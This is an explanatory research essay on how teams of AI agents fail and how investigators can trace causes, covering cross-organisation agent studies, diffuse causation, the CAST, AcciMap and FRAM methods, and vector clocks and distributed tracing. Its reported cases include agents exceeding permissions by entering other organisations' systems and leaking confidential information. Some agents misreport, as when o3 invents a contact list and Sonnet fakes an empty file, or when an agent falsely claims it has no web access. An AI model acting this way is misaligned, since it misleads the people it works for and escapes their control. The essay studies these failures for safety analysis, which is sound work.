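Most of this research covers agents that act for the same person or organisation and share one goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 224 were legal tasks, and the rest included customer records, security incidents, auctions and contract negotiations. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Codex with two versions of GPT-5.6, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. Each agent ran in its own container, with private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message.

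The researchers sorted the failures into 20 types and reported three findings that held across all the models and scenarios. One was that agents contacted each other mainly when the task's wording prompted them to. In one legal task, the lead agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although it could have messaged a colleague in its directory who had the report.

They also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, a team had to find who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent had web access. After its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, that agent told the agent responsible for the answer that it had no web access, and the team scored zero. In another run, an agent with the same access tried a command-line program instead and found the result. The agent that received the false report behaved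 reasonably, but the agent that sent it had made a plain error.

The third finding is that agents can score well overall and still behave badly. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the service failure.

A few of the runs come closer to failures caused by correct actions combining badly. In one legal task, the lead agent asked several specialists for help, and some of them asked each other for information before replying. The lead waited four times, received an answer from the financial analyst, and filed its memorandum. The technical specialist, who had the expert's report, was waiting for the same analyst. By the time the specialist gave up waiting and sent its assessment, the lead had finished. Each agent had a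 sensible reason to wait or to stop waiting, though one could blame the lead for filing while a request was still open. The memorandum scored 0.95 out of 1, so the failure did little harm. Across the study, leads of larger teams filed too early more often.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged the traces partly with AI tools and checked the important tags by hand. They claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. They also warn that an outside observer cannot tell whether a false statement was a mistake or deliberate without logs of what the agent had access to.

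### Diffuse causation

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to say which agent caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. In the third case, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because several actions, each sensible on its own, produced the harm together. The three-agent example is a failure of this third kind.

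Small changes to the three-agent example produce each of these.

| Reason | What happened to the database | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records | The list does not record which agent removed an instance | Better logs |
| Decisive step hard to find | A bug made the cost agent remove three instances, and that entry is buried among thousands | Better analysis |
| Diffuse causation | The agents followed their rules, as in the original example | Examining the rules together |

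Reid and colleagues describe the first two as matters of better record-keeping. That is right for the first, but in the second the investigator already has a complete record and needs a better way to search it. Researchers are developing methods for locating the responsible step. With diffuse causation, even a perfect search would not find a faulty step, and Reid and colleagues conclude that the outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

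Whether a failure has a decisive step depends on how the term is defined. Research on agent failures usually defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If "correction" can mean changing any action, the three-agent example has a decisive step, because the database would have handled the load if the performance agent had never ordered new instances. A program that searched for the decisive step might then identify the performance agent, and an engineer might switch off the only agent that was adding capacity, even though its order was a sensible response to a busy database. If "correction" means fixing a mistake, the example has no decisive step, because no agent made a mistake, and the causation is diffuse.

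The label also depends on knowing that each action was reasonable. Anyone can check the actions of the scripts in the example against their rules. A language model with the goal "cut spending on idle servers" has no such rule, so two investigators could read the same complete trace and disagree. One might say that the agent did as it was told, while the other might say that it should have checked whether the new instances were working.

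### Experiments with agents that each seem safe

Reid and colleagues warn that agents that each pass their own safety tests may still form an unsafe system, but they cite a position paper rather than an experiment. Some recent experiments are relevant to the claim, though none tests it exactly as stated.

The closest match comes from Heng (2026) in *Global Coherence*. Three agents worked on a shared task as planner, executor and verifier, with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. No agent was responsible for keeping the team within that limit. Heng, who works at Tote AI, ran the task five times under each of three conditions.

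| Condition | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Agents could see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams used about three times their allowance. According to Heng, each agent had good reasons for its commands and no single command was a mistake. Suppose a team ran exactly 60 commands against a limit of 20. Removing any one command would still leave 59, so no command passes the but-for test for breaking the limit. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each command has a degree of responsibility of 1/40, because 39 others would have to be removed before removing that one brought the team within the limit.

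Only the first condition, in which agents could not see how much the others had used, is a good example of diffuse causation. In the second, agents could see that the allowance was gone and ran more commands anyway. That looks more like neglecting a rule, and it suggests that giving agents more information may not be enough. Enforcing the limit did not reduce average progress on the task. But each condition had only five runs, and the only harm was an exceeded test budget.

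Heng also proves that an agent can be sure of acting validly only if, whenever several situations look the same to it, at least one action is valid in all of them. If *k* situations look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best the agent can do in the worst case is guess, with a 1/*k* chance of being right.

In the three-agent example, the cost agent sees eight listed instances at minute 1 but can't tell from the list whether all eight are serving or only four. If its only duty is to avoid an overload, it can follow a cautious rule and leave the instances alone in either case. If it must also remove any spare capacity, it has to remove at least one instance if all eight are serving, but none if only four are. No rule based on the list alone can be right in both cases, so the agent would have to find out which instances are working.

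Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams changed, reversed and reapplied a shared setting, and a language model had to identify the current version. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last change. Without it, three histories looked identical, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, about as many as it would by guessing. Longer reasoning, reviewers and majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. The tasks withheld that fact by design. An agent at work can often look for missing information, although Shekkizhar and colleagues' results suggest that it may not do so.

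In another of Heng's tests, agents that each saw part of a set of records had to merge the records, and 9 of 40 merges contained conflicting identities. Comparing the records two at a time caught none of the conflicts, but checking the whole network removed all nine. This supports testing the combined system, as Reid and colleagues recommend, rather than each agent or handover separately.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on requests that sounded harmless but could lead to damage, comparing the same models alone and in teams. Models with safety training completed the harmful action more often inside multi-agent frameworks than alone. The paper calls this a fundamental flaw of multi-agent systems, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because a framework also changes the instructions and how much of the task each model sees. Some agents were hardly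 safe even alone. OpenCUA-72B, an open-source model, had a 78.6% attack success rate on system sabotage tasks.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein tested four models in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) and found that agents trying to help one another could harm an uninvolved team, even when they acted within their own permissions.

### How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

Many of the clearest accounts of agents causing trouble while working correctly are invented, including Vaccaro's database outage and the flight to Sydney. This may be partly because few companies run systems of connected agents yet. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Many had several agents, but these interacted mostly by accident, through shared documents, calendars or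 code. The main exception was programming tools, which often start several agents to work on parts of a job.

This may be changing for the kind of work in the three-agent example. Microsoft sells an agent that responds to incidents across a company's computing infrastructure, and the Australian telephone company Telstra has tested agents that detect network outages and move important applications to healthy equipment. Such agents could change the conditions that other automation depends on, as the performance agent does in the example.

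Agents have failed in real use, but not necessarily in this way. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 such incidents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. These resemble the overloads in cloud computing, but a single agent can get stuck in a loop or retry forever without any other agent being involved.

Shekkizhar and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation while working on their tasks. They cite OpenAI's account of one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents in these incidents exceeded their permissions, so their actions were not locally correct.

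In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, one agent's error grew through the other agents' responses. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Then o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet found nothing, but instead of reporting this, it created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents searched for four days and spent more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

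Several faults combined in this case, which makes it closer to Three Mile Island than to the three-agent example. An investigator could reasonably begin with o3's invention, since nobody would have searched without it, but Sonnet's file made the invention believable and the agents' stored memories kept the search going. A company that had the same trouble in private might never report it. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations tend to discover such incidents internally and do not share what they learn.

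## How do accident investigators map interactions?

Safety researchers have developed several methods for analyzing accidents that many people and machines contributed to. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) names three of the most widely used. With Nancy Leveson's CAST, investigators look for weaknesses in how people and machines control one another. With Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap, they place contributing factors on levels, from equipment up to government, and draw links between them. With Erik Hollnagel's FRAM, they examine how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. None of the three requires a broken part as a starting point, so an investigator could use any of them on the three-agent example.

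### Safety as a control problem

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies Leveson's accident theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that engineers needed a better and less subjective understanding of why accidents occur. STAMP treats a chain of failures as a special case and also covers accidents caused by design errors, poor oversight, or interactions among parts that all work.

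The theory's basic unit is a loop in which a controller, such as a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. In software this can be a few stored variables. Accidents often happen when the process model no longer matches the process because the feedback was wrong, late or missing. In 2016 the European Mars lander Schiaparelli calculated that its altitude was below zero when it was still 3.7 kilometres up, because a motion sensor had reached the top of its range. The lander dropped its parachute, shut off its thrusters, and hit the ground at about 300 kilometres per hour.

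These loops are stacked in levels. An operator controls a machine, managers control the operator's work, and a regulator oversees the company. Higher levels send down policies and standards and receive reports from below. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017), Leveson uses "control" broadly to cover a relief valve, a training course, a law and even a workforce's shared habits. Each level has to enforce safety constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure, on the level below. In this theory, an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint.

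Leveson writes that in STAMP every accident has the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent the loss. This is nearly true by definition, since a loss happens only when the controls don't prevent it. The theory is useful only if it helps an investigator find which control loop was inadequate and why.

### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had just replaced the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up a reaction, and operators were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene before restarting it. Leveson gives the sequence:

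1. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, which produced gas and raised the pressure.
2. Liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, because liquid must not get into it.
3. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas.
4. The operators went on heating the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor burst.

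The blast hit two people working opposite the unit. The automatic system and the relief devices had all worked as designed.

The operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot, a decision Leveson explains through their process model. They expected alarms and swings in pressure during a restart. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the control room didn't display how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly and believed, as the plant's designers did, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

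That belief had been correct for the original catalyst, which tests had shown was safe, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites, without an explosion.

Moerdijk is a clear example of an accident in which equipment met its specification, but people there also broke rules. Shell's staff did not properly follow its procedures for reviewing the risks of a change, and managers staffed the restart with operators who lacked the qualifications that the company's own safety report required.

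### The steps of CAST

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an investigation into five steps, according to a summary by the software developer Joel Parker Henderson, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*:

1. Assemble the basic facts. Define the system, the loss, the hazardous state that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented that state. Describe the events without blame, and write down questions to answer later.
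2. Draw the control structure as it was at the time.
3. Examine each controller in turn. Find out what it contributed, what its process model was, and why its actions made sense in the circumstances.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor coordination, economic pressure or changes over time.
5. Recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each, and check whether they work.

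Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list the traps the method is meant to avoid, including hindsight and a preoccupation with blame. Phrases such as "should have" and "if only" are warning signs of hindsight. Leveson considers blame a matter for the courts. People who fear blame hide information, and investigators often stop once they have found someone to punish.

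The questions from the first step can be as useful as the answers. Leveson had only the Dutch Safety Board's published report on Moerdijk, so where facts were missing she wrote the questions an investigator using CAST would have asked. She says in a footnote that she knows very little about chemical engineering. An outsider can therefore use CAST to find gaps in an inquiry, but not to fill them once the inquiry has closed.

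### CAST and the three agents

In the three-agent example, the loss is 108,000 unserved requests. The hazardous state is a load greater than the capacity of the instances that are actually serving, and the constraint is that the load must never exceed that capacity. This first step already involves a choice. If the investigator had written the constraint as "never remove a serving instance while others are starting", the inquiry would have focused on the cost agent from the start.

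In the control structure, three agents control one database tier. Each gets feedback from the load and the shared list of instances, and no line connects one agent to another. Above each agent are the people who wrote its rule. Suppose these are three separate teams whose managers meet only to discuss budgets.

The third step compares what each agent's process model contained with the real state of the tier.

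| Agent and time | Action | Process model | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance agent, minute 0 | Orders four instances | 4 instances, 70% use | 4 serving, 70% use |
| Cost agent, minute 1 | Removes the oldest instance | 8 instances, 35% use | 4 serving, 70% use |
| Routing agent, minute 2 | Sends 800 more requests per second | 7 instances, capacity 7,000 | 3 serving, capacity 3,000 |

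The cost agent counted every listed instance as serving. The number listed and the number serving would have been the same on any night when no instance was starting up, so the rule could have worked for months.

No feedback corrected the error. Even during the overload, the list showed only 51% use. The performance agent adds capacity at 70%, so it did nothing when the tier most needed more instances.

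Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four types:

- The controller takes an action that leads to a hazard.
- The controller does not take an action that safety requires.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

The cost agent's removal could equally belong to the first type or the third, because it would have been harmless if the agent had waited until minute 5, when all eight instances were serving. The routing agent's extra traffic could also be either type, for the same reason. An engineer who chose the first type might forbid the action, while one who chose the third would delay it.

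In the fourth step, investigators look beyond the individual agents. Each team was responsible for its own rule, but nobody was responsible for what happened when two agents changed the tier within a few minutes of each other. A search through the agents' actions would not have found this missing ownership, because it is not an action. CAST would also lead investigators to ask whether the list once served a different purpose, for which counting new instances immediately made sense, and whether the teams had ever tested the agents together. The example doesn't include the information needed to answer these questions.

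The recommendations might be these:

- Mark each instance on the list as "starting" or "serving".
- Have the cost and routing agents count only the instances that are serving, while the performance agent also counts those it has ordered.
- Raise an alarm when requests go unserved, whatever the list shows.
- Appoint one person to approve any rule that lets an agent change capacity or traffic, and to test it with the others.

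CAST does not rank them. Leveson offers some guidance by separating events (what happened) from the conditions that produced them (who and how) and the systemic factors behind those conditions (why). She expects correcting systemic factors to prevent the widest range of losses. In the example, that favours appointing an owner for joint changes, who could also catch problems with agents the company has not bought yet. But the owner would have prevented this failure only by noticing the problem with the list, whereas counting only serving instances would certainly have prevented it, as the arithmetic shows. An organisation that can make only one of these repairs has to weigh reliably preventing this failure against the chance of preventing a wider range of failures if the owner is vigilant.

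### AcciMap

Rasmussen set out the ideas behind AcciMap in 1997. To make an AcciMap, an investigator draws a horizontal band for each level of society that might have influenced the accident, places the contributing factors in the bands and links each factor to those it affected. Leveson regards Rasmussen's model as similar to hers, but notes that it ties the explanation to a chain of events and treats engineering and manufacturing only as inputs.

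Six levels are common, and investigators can add their own. The table shows where the factors in the three-agent example would go. The example has no government or regulator, so the top two levels contain questions.

| Level | Factors in the three-agent example |
|---|---|
| Government | Does any law cover services that depend on this database? |
| Regulators and associations | Does any industry standard require joint tests of agents? |
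| Company | Keeps only four instances running at 70% use |
| Management | Gives each agent to a separate team; nobody approves joint changes |
| Staff | Wrote the rules separately; put new instances on the list immediately |
| Work and technology | Five-minute start; the three agents' actions; the overload |

One line would run from the company-level budget to the small number of instances, and then to the overload. Another would run from the separate teams to the rules, then to the removal of a serving instance, and then to the same overload. CAST can also include the budget, but AcciMap makes it harder to forget because an empty band is easy to notice. The European grid operators' tree of causes for the Iberian blackout is a similar diagram without the bands.

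The map does not show when anything happened or how strongly one factor affected another. It also uses the same kind of line for different relationships. The line from "separate teams" to "rules written separately" means that the first made the second more likely, while the line from the cost agent's removal to the overload means that the overload would not have happened without the removal. An investigator can use the but-for test to check lines for the agents' own actions, but nobody can recalculate what three managers would have done under a different budget.

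Volunteers from industry, universities and safety authorities tried AcciMap and other methods on real accidents for the European Commission. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) reports that one team found AcciMap's principles easy to understand and liked being able to adapt the map to the case. But the team also complained that tracing each piece of information to the right level took intensive work, and warned that people might reject the method because it has no standard form. Another team recommended first making a simple timeline to put the events in order, then an AcciMap to look for underlying factors.

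### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which he set out in a 2012 book, begins with the activities, or functions, that normally make a system work. The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function can be the input, precondition or control of another.

The analyst next asks how each function varies in everyday operation. A delivery may be a little late or an instruction a little vague, and people usually adjust. Hollnagel proposes that several small variations, none of them unusual, can occasionally cause an accident by reinforcing each other, the way well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

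The cost agent's function, "remove a spare instance", looks like this:

| Aspect | In the three-agent example |
|---|---|
| Input | Listed use below 50% |
| Output | One instance fewer |
| Precondition | None specified |
| Resource | The instances on the list |
| Control | The rule to choose the oldest |
| Time | At most once in ten minutes |

The missing rule belongs in the blank precondition. An analyst who fills in this table before an accident would have to ask what should be true before the agent removes an instance. One sensible answer is that the remaining instances on the list are serving.

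FRAM also draws attention to the start-up time, which is easy to treat as fixed. Suppose that a new instance takes *s* minutes to start and the agents act as before. If *s* is 2 or less, the new instances are ready by the time the routing agent sends its extra traffic, and no requests are lost. If *s* is more than 2, the shortfall of 600 requests per second lasts from minute 2 until minute *s*, so the system loses 600 × 60 × (*s* − 2) requests. That is 36,000 requests for a three-minute start and 108,000 for a five-minute start. The company could have run the same three agents safely for years with a start-up time of 90 seconds, and then lost requests after moving to machines that took more than two minutes to start.

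In the original example, every time and threshold is fixed, so FRAM helps less with explaining that night's failure than with working out when it might happen again. FRAM would be more useful if the cost agent were a language model, whose choices can differ from run to run. The failure would then happen only if the start was slow and the agent didn't wait long enough.

### Do different analysts reach the same result?

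An investigator chooses the constraint in CAST, the links in AcciMap and the functions in FRAM. If another investigator would choose differently, a company's repairs depend partly on whom it hires. Most comparisons of these methods have looked at how usable and useful they are. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* mentions those by Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) and by Underwood and Waterson (2014), among others. *Models and methods for collision analysis* used one car crash to judge eight methods against systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria, to help choose one for a proposed British road-accident investigation branch. A method can do well on such criteria and still give different results when different investigators use it.

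*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports a study in which researchers trained safety professionals in Queensland, Australia, in October and November 2020 to use AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, which assigns factors to the tasks people and machines were carrying out. The participants worked alone, with an hour for each method, to analyse a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. Of the 43 people who came to the first workshop, 30 provided complete results. The researchers compared each of these 30 participants' second analyses with their first, and compared the analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

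The main measure was the hit rate, the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in another. The researchers considered a rate above 0.8 acceptable. The first column of figures gives averages, and the second gives medians.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: put a factor on a level | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: link two factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
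| CAST: match a factor to a control or feedback path | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classify the failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |

None of these figures reaches 0.8. The results for links are the most troubling, because links distinguish a map of interactions from a list of factors. After a month, people reproduced only about a third of their own links. The weak agreement on classification is less surprising, because the cost agent's action easily fits two of Leveson's types.

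When the researchers combined the results of both tasks, analysts agreed with one another more when using CAST (0.57) than when using AcciMap or AcciNet (0.42 each). The researchers recommend CAST particularly to people who work alone or in small teams. That advice may be sound, but the tasks were not equally hard. For CAST, participants received 17 factors and a finished control structure. For AcciMap, they received 37 factors and had to decide which of the 666 possible pairs to link. The two methods scored similarly, at 0.61 and 0.57, on the more comparable task of placing factors.

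Real investigators could do better than this, because they usually have more than an hour and most of the participants were new to the methods. Only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high before the training. But real investigators could also do worse, because they have to find the contributing factors themselves. The researchers supplied these factors to separate the effect of the method from skill in reading a report, so the study leaves out one large source of disagreement.

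The same paper describes some smaller studies that suggest how large it might be. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between analysts who used CAST, by 38% between those who used AcciMap, and by as little as 8% between the two methods. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) gave a health-care case to three teams, who drew AcciMaps with 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more about the physical events and the people directly involved than about the organisation above them. This is a problem for both methods, because their main advantage over a simple chain of events is supposed to be at those upper levels.

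Two analysts can disagree without either being wrong, since each may list true factors but stop at different points. Their analyses can be combined, but the Queensland researchers warn against this where reliability is low, because the result will include the analysts' mistakes as well as their insights. Hulme and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared newly trained analysts with experts on the same three methods and found a weak to moderate correlation, though even a strong one would have shown only that beginners can learn to agree with experts.

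### Cost and results

In the benchmarking exercise for the European Commission, six of the eleven volunteer teams finished. Nearly half of the methods took a few days to apply, but both teams that evaluated AcciMap reported needing weeks, even with investigations that others had already completed. Allford and Wood add that many inspectors who have to review accident reports know chemical processes well but have little training in investigation. A method that takes weeks and requires a specialist will probably be used only for major accidents.

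The teams also found that a method could not supply information that the original inquiry had not sought. Using CAST, the analysts raised many questions about Shell's safety culture that the official report on Moerdijk did not answer, so they could only speculate. One participant summed this up as "You find what you seek", which is close to the title of Lundberg and colleagues' study of investigation manuals.

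None of the tests above measured whether organisations that use these methods have fewer accidents afterwards. That is harder to find out, because serious accidents are rare and a company that pays for a thorough investigation probably differs from the rest in many other ways.

The closest thing to a test of results concerns STPA, a method that uses Leveson's theory to look for possible accidents before they happen. Leveson describes a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it opened, using HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard technique, in which specialists go through a design and ask what would happen if, say, a flow stopped. The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut a gas supply valve automatically when another part of the plant tripped, and this omission later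 contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then studied the same design and anticipated the fire's causes, with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

This is encouraging, especially because the team without inside knowledge of the plant did better. But the researchers chose a system where HAZOP had already missed something important, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP on the main point. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had found a problem that STPA might miss. Leveson, who has the most reason to favor STPA, writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and that more are needed, including comparisons of cost. She also notes that earlier studies were often biased against STPA because they compared expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

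The complaint about unmanageably long lists can also apply to an older method that looks for individual deviations, as the 436 actions show. CAST's list for the three-agent example had only four items, but it could be longer for a real company, which has more than three controllers, each of which might have had a better process model.

### Use on AI incidents

People have used CAST on a wide range of losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) mentions its use on NASA failures after launch, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Braden Brower applied it in 2025 to suicide and substance abuse among sailors during an aircraft carrier's overhaul, in a master's thesis listed by PSAS, MIT's group for Leveson's methods.

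Most recent work on AI proposes these methods or applies them before an accident happens. The study of the Uber crash is an exception, although the researchers used the crash mainly to test the methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that developers should analyse a system before releasing it and keep the diagrams. If a serious incident occurred, investigators could start a CAST analysis from the existing control structure instead of spending the first days drawing one, but they would also inherit anything the developer had overlooked. If the company in the three-agent example had drawn its structure beforehand and shown the list as accurate feedback, the investigators might have trusted the list too.

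*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the related criticism that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst has chosen. The more detailed the analysis is within that frame, the easier it is to assume that the system is safe because the analysis is complete. The paper leaves open whether the method will also be useful for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is more optimistic. It uses STPA to identify ways people could lose control of an AI system, but the system it studies has a very simple control structure, and it leaves very advanced AI to future research.

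*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers an agent-specific framework that sorts causes into the system's design, the context in which the agent was working, and the mental demands of its task. In the three-agent example, the unmarked list would belong to the design and the recent order to the context. Mental demands would matter more if the cost agent were a language model that had to work out what "spare" meant.

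Leveson's process model also seems useful for agents, as the imaginary contact list in the AI Village shows. An empty file with a plausible name misled the other agents, much as the instance list misled the cost agent. The cost agent received no feedback that could have corrected it, but people repeatedly told the AI Village agents that the contact list did not exist. An investigator using CAST would therefore ask why that feedback had so little effect, and would examine the agents' stored memories and whose messages they gave most weight.

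The process model is harder to establish for a language model than for a script. The cost agent's process model is two numbers, the load and the instance count, which anyone can look up. A language model may have thousands of words in its context when it acts, including the correct information, and still rely on something else. To fill in the "process model" column for such an agent, an investigator needs at least a record of everything the agent had received by then, and must still infer which parts it used.

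## What records show how one action affected another?

If each of the three agents in the database example kept its own log, none of the logs would show a mistake. The cost agent's log, for instance, would correctly show 35% use and one removal, but not that the performance agent's order had just halved that percentage.

Sorting the entries by timestamp can add to the confusion, because clocks are not always synchronised. If the cost agent's clock were two minutes slow, its log would place the removal one minute before the performance agent's order. Recorded usage was still 70% at that point, so the cost agent would appear to have broken its rule against removing instances when usage is above 50%. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had a similar problem with badly synchronised clocks at power plants.

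The information that an agent acted on may also have disappeared. An engineer who opens the list of instances the next morning finds seven, all serving, at 51% use. The list doesn't show that four of them were still starting when the cost agent counted them. The AI agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) could even edit the files containing their own operating instructions, which the software gave to the model again at every turn. Reading those files after a failure would not necessarily show which instructions the agent had at the time.

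### Order without clocks

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport found a way to put events in order without relying on clocks. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process (a single running program, for example), the earlier one happened before the later one.
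2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

Lamport points out that "A happened before B" means that A could have affected B. If neither of two events happened before the other in this sense, they are concurrent, and neither could have affected the other, even if a clock would put them an hour apart.

Vector clocks let a program work out from the records whether one event could have affected another. *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1992) gives the rules. Each process keeps a list of numbers, one for every process in the system, and adds 1 to its own number at each event. It attaches the list to every message it sends. When a process receives a message, it also compares the attached list with its own and keeps the larger number in each position.

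Here is an example with three processes, A, B and C, whose lists all start at (0, 0, 0):

| Event | Vector (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| A sends a message to B | (1, 0, 0) |
| B receives the message | (1, 1, 0) |
| C restarts a server | (0, 0, 1) |

No number in the first vector is larger than the corresponding number in the second, so the first event happened before the second. The second and third vectors each have a number larger than the corresponding number in the other, so those events are concurrent. Information about the restart could not have reached B, nor could information about the message have reached C.

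The order of events shows only that an earlier event may have influenced a later one. B may have received A's message and then done something it would have done anyway. Cheriton and Skeen (1993) call this false causality in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*. In their example, a process sends a message just after receiving another, but an internal timer prompted it to send.

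The method can also miss real influence. In an example from Lamport, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The computers may put the second request first, because they have no record of the call.

Cheriton and Skeen describe the same problem with a shared database. In a factory, one copy of a control program receives an instruction to start processing a batch, and another copy soon receives one to stop. Both update the same database and then announce what they have done. The announcements can arrive in the wrong order, so another program concludes that the batch is still being processed. The two copies affect each other through the database, which the message system does not track. Cheriton and Skeen propose giving the batch's database record a version number that goes up with every change, and including that number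 in the announcements.

The three agents in the database example send each other no messages. If each took one action, their vectors would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an investigator would conclude that no agent could have influenced another. The vector clocks would be working correctly, but Schwarz and Mattern's model assumes that processes share no memory and communicate only by messages. To use it here, the investigator would have to treat the list of instances as a fourth process and count every reading or change of the list as a message.

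### Following a request from program to program

Distributed tracing, which many companies use to find faults in large services, records the chain of calls that a single request sets off. When a customer opens a page in an online shop, the web server might give the request the trace identifier 7F. The server includes 7F in its call to the stock service, which passes it on to the database. Each program records its work as a span, with the start and end times, the trace identifier, the span's own identifier and the identifier of the span that called it. An engineer can then collect every span marked 7F and arrange them into a tree of calls.

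*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google built a system for tracing requests between programs. Most of Google's programs used the same few software libraries to call each other, so engineers could add tracing to those libraries without changing each program. The tree of calls also helps when clocks are inaccurate. The other program must do its work after the caller sends the request and before the caller receives the reply, so those two times limit when the work could have happened.

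Engineers working on Google's search service used Dapper traces to find many slow, resource-intensive queries caused by unintended interactions between services. These interactions appeared in the traces because the services were calling each other. They were often easy to correct, but had been hard to identify before Dapper.

The three agents never call each other. Each time one runs, it reads the list and acts, which starts a new trace with a new identifier. This produces three short, correct traces with nothing to connect them. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in Dapper. A request may be slow only because other requests were ahead of it in a queue, and its own trace may not show them. Dapper also occasionally linked unrelated events.

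Sampling widens the gap. To save resources, Dapper's first production version kept on average one trace in 1,024. The engineers argued that in a busy service, any important pattern would occur thousands of times, so some examples would be kept. That works for a recurring slowdown but not for a failure that happens once. If a company sampled the three agents' traces independently at that rate, the chance of keeping all three would be about one in a billion. Agents that act every few minutes produce few traces, so the company could keep them all.

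Tracing can still provide part of the answer. Google labelled every operation on Bigtable, its shared storage system, with the table's name, and one team used these labels to work out which programs depended on which tables. A similar label on the list of instances would show that all three agents had used it. An investigator would then need to know which version each agent had read and what it had changed.

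### The three agents as a graph of reads and writes

The table gives the list a new version number each time an agent changes it.

| Minute | Component | What it read or received | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performance agent | List version 1 (4 instances); load of 2,800 | List version 2 (8 instances) |
| 1 | Cost agent | List version 2 (8 instances); load of 2,800 | List version 3 (7 instances); serving instances fall from 4 to 3 |
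| 2 | Routing agent | List version 3 (7 instances); load of 2,800 | Load rises to 3,600 |
| 2 to 5 | Database | Load of 3,600 on 3 serving instances | 108,000 requests go unserved |
| 5 | New instances | The order from minute 0 | Serving instances rise from 3 to 7 |

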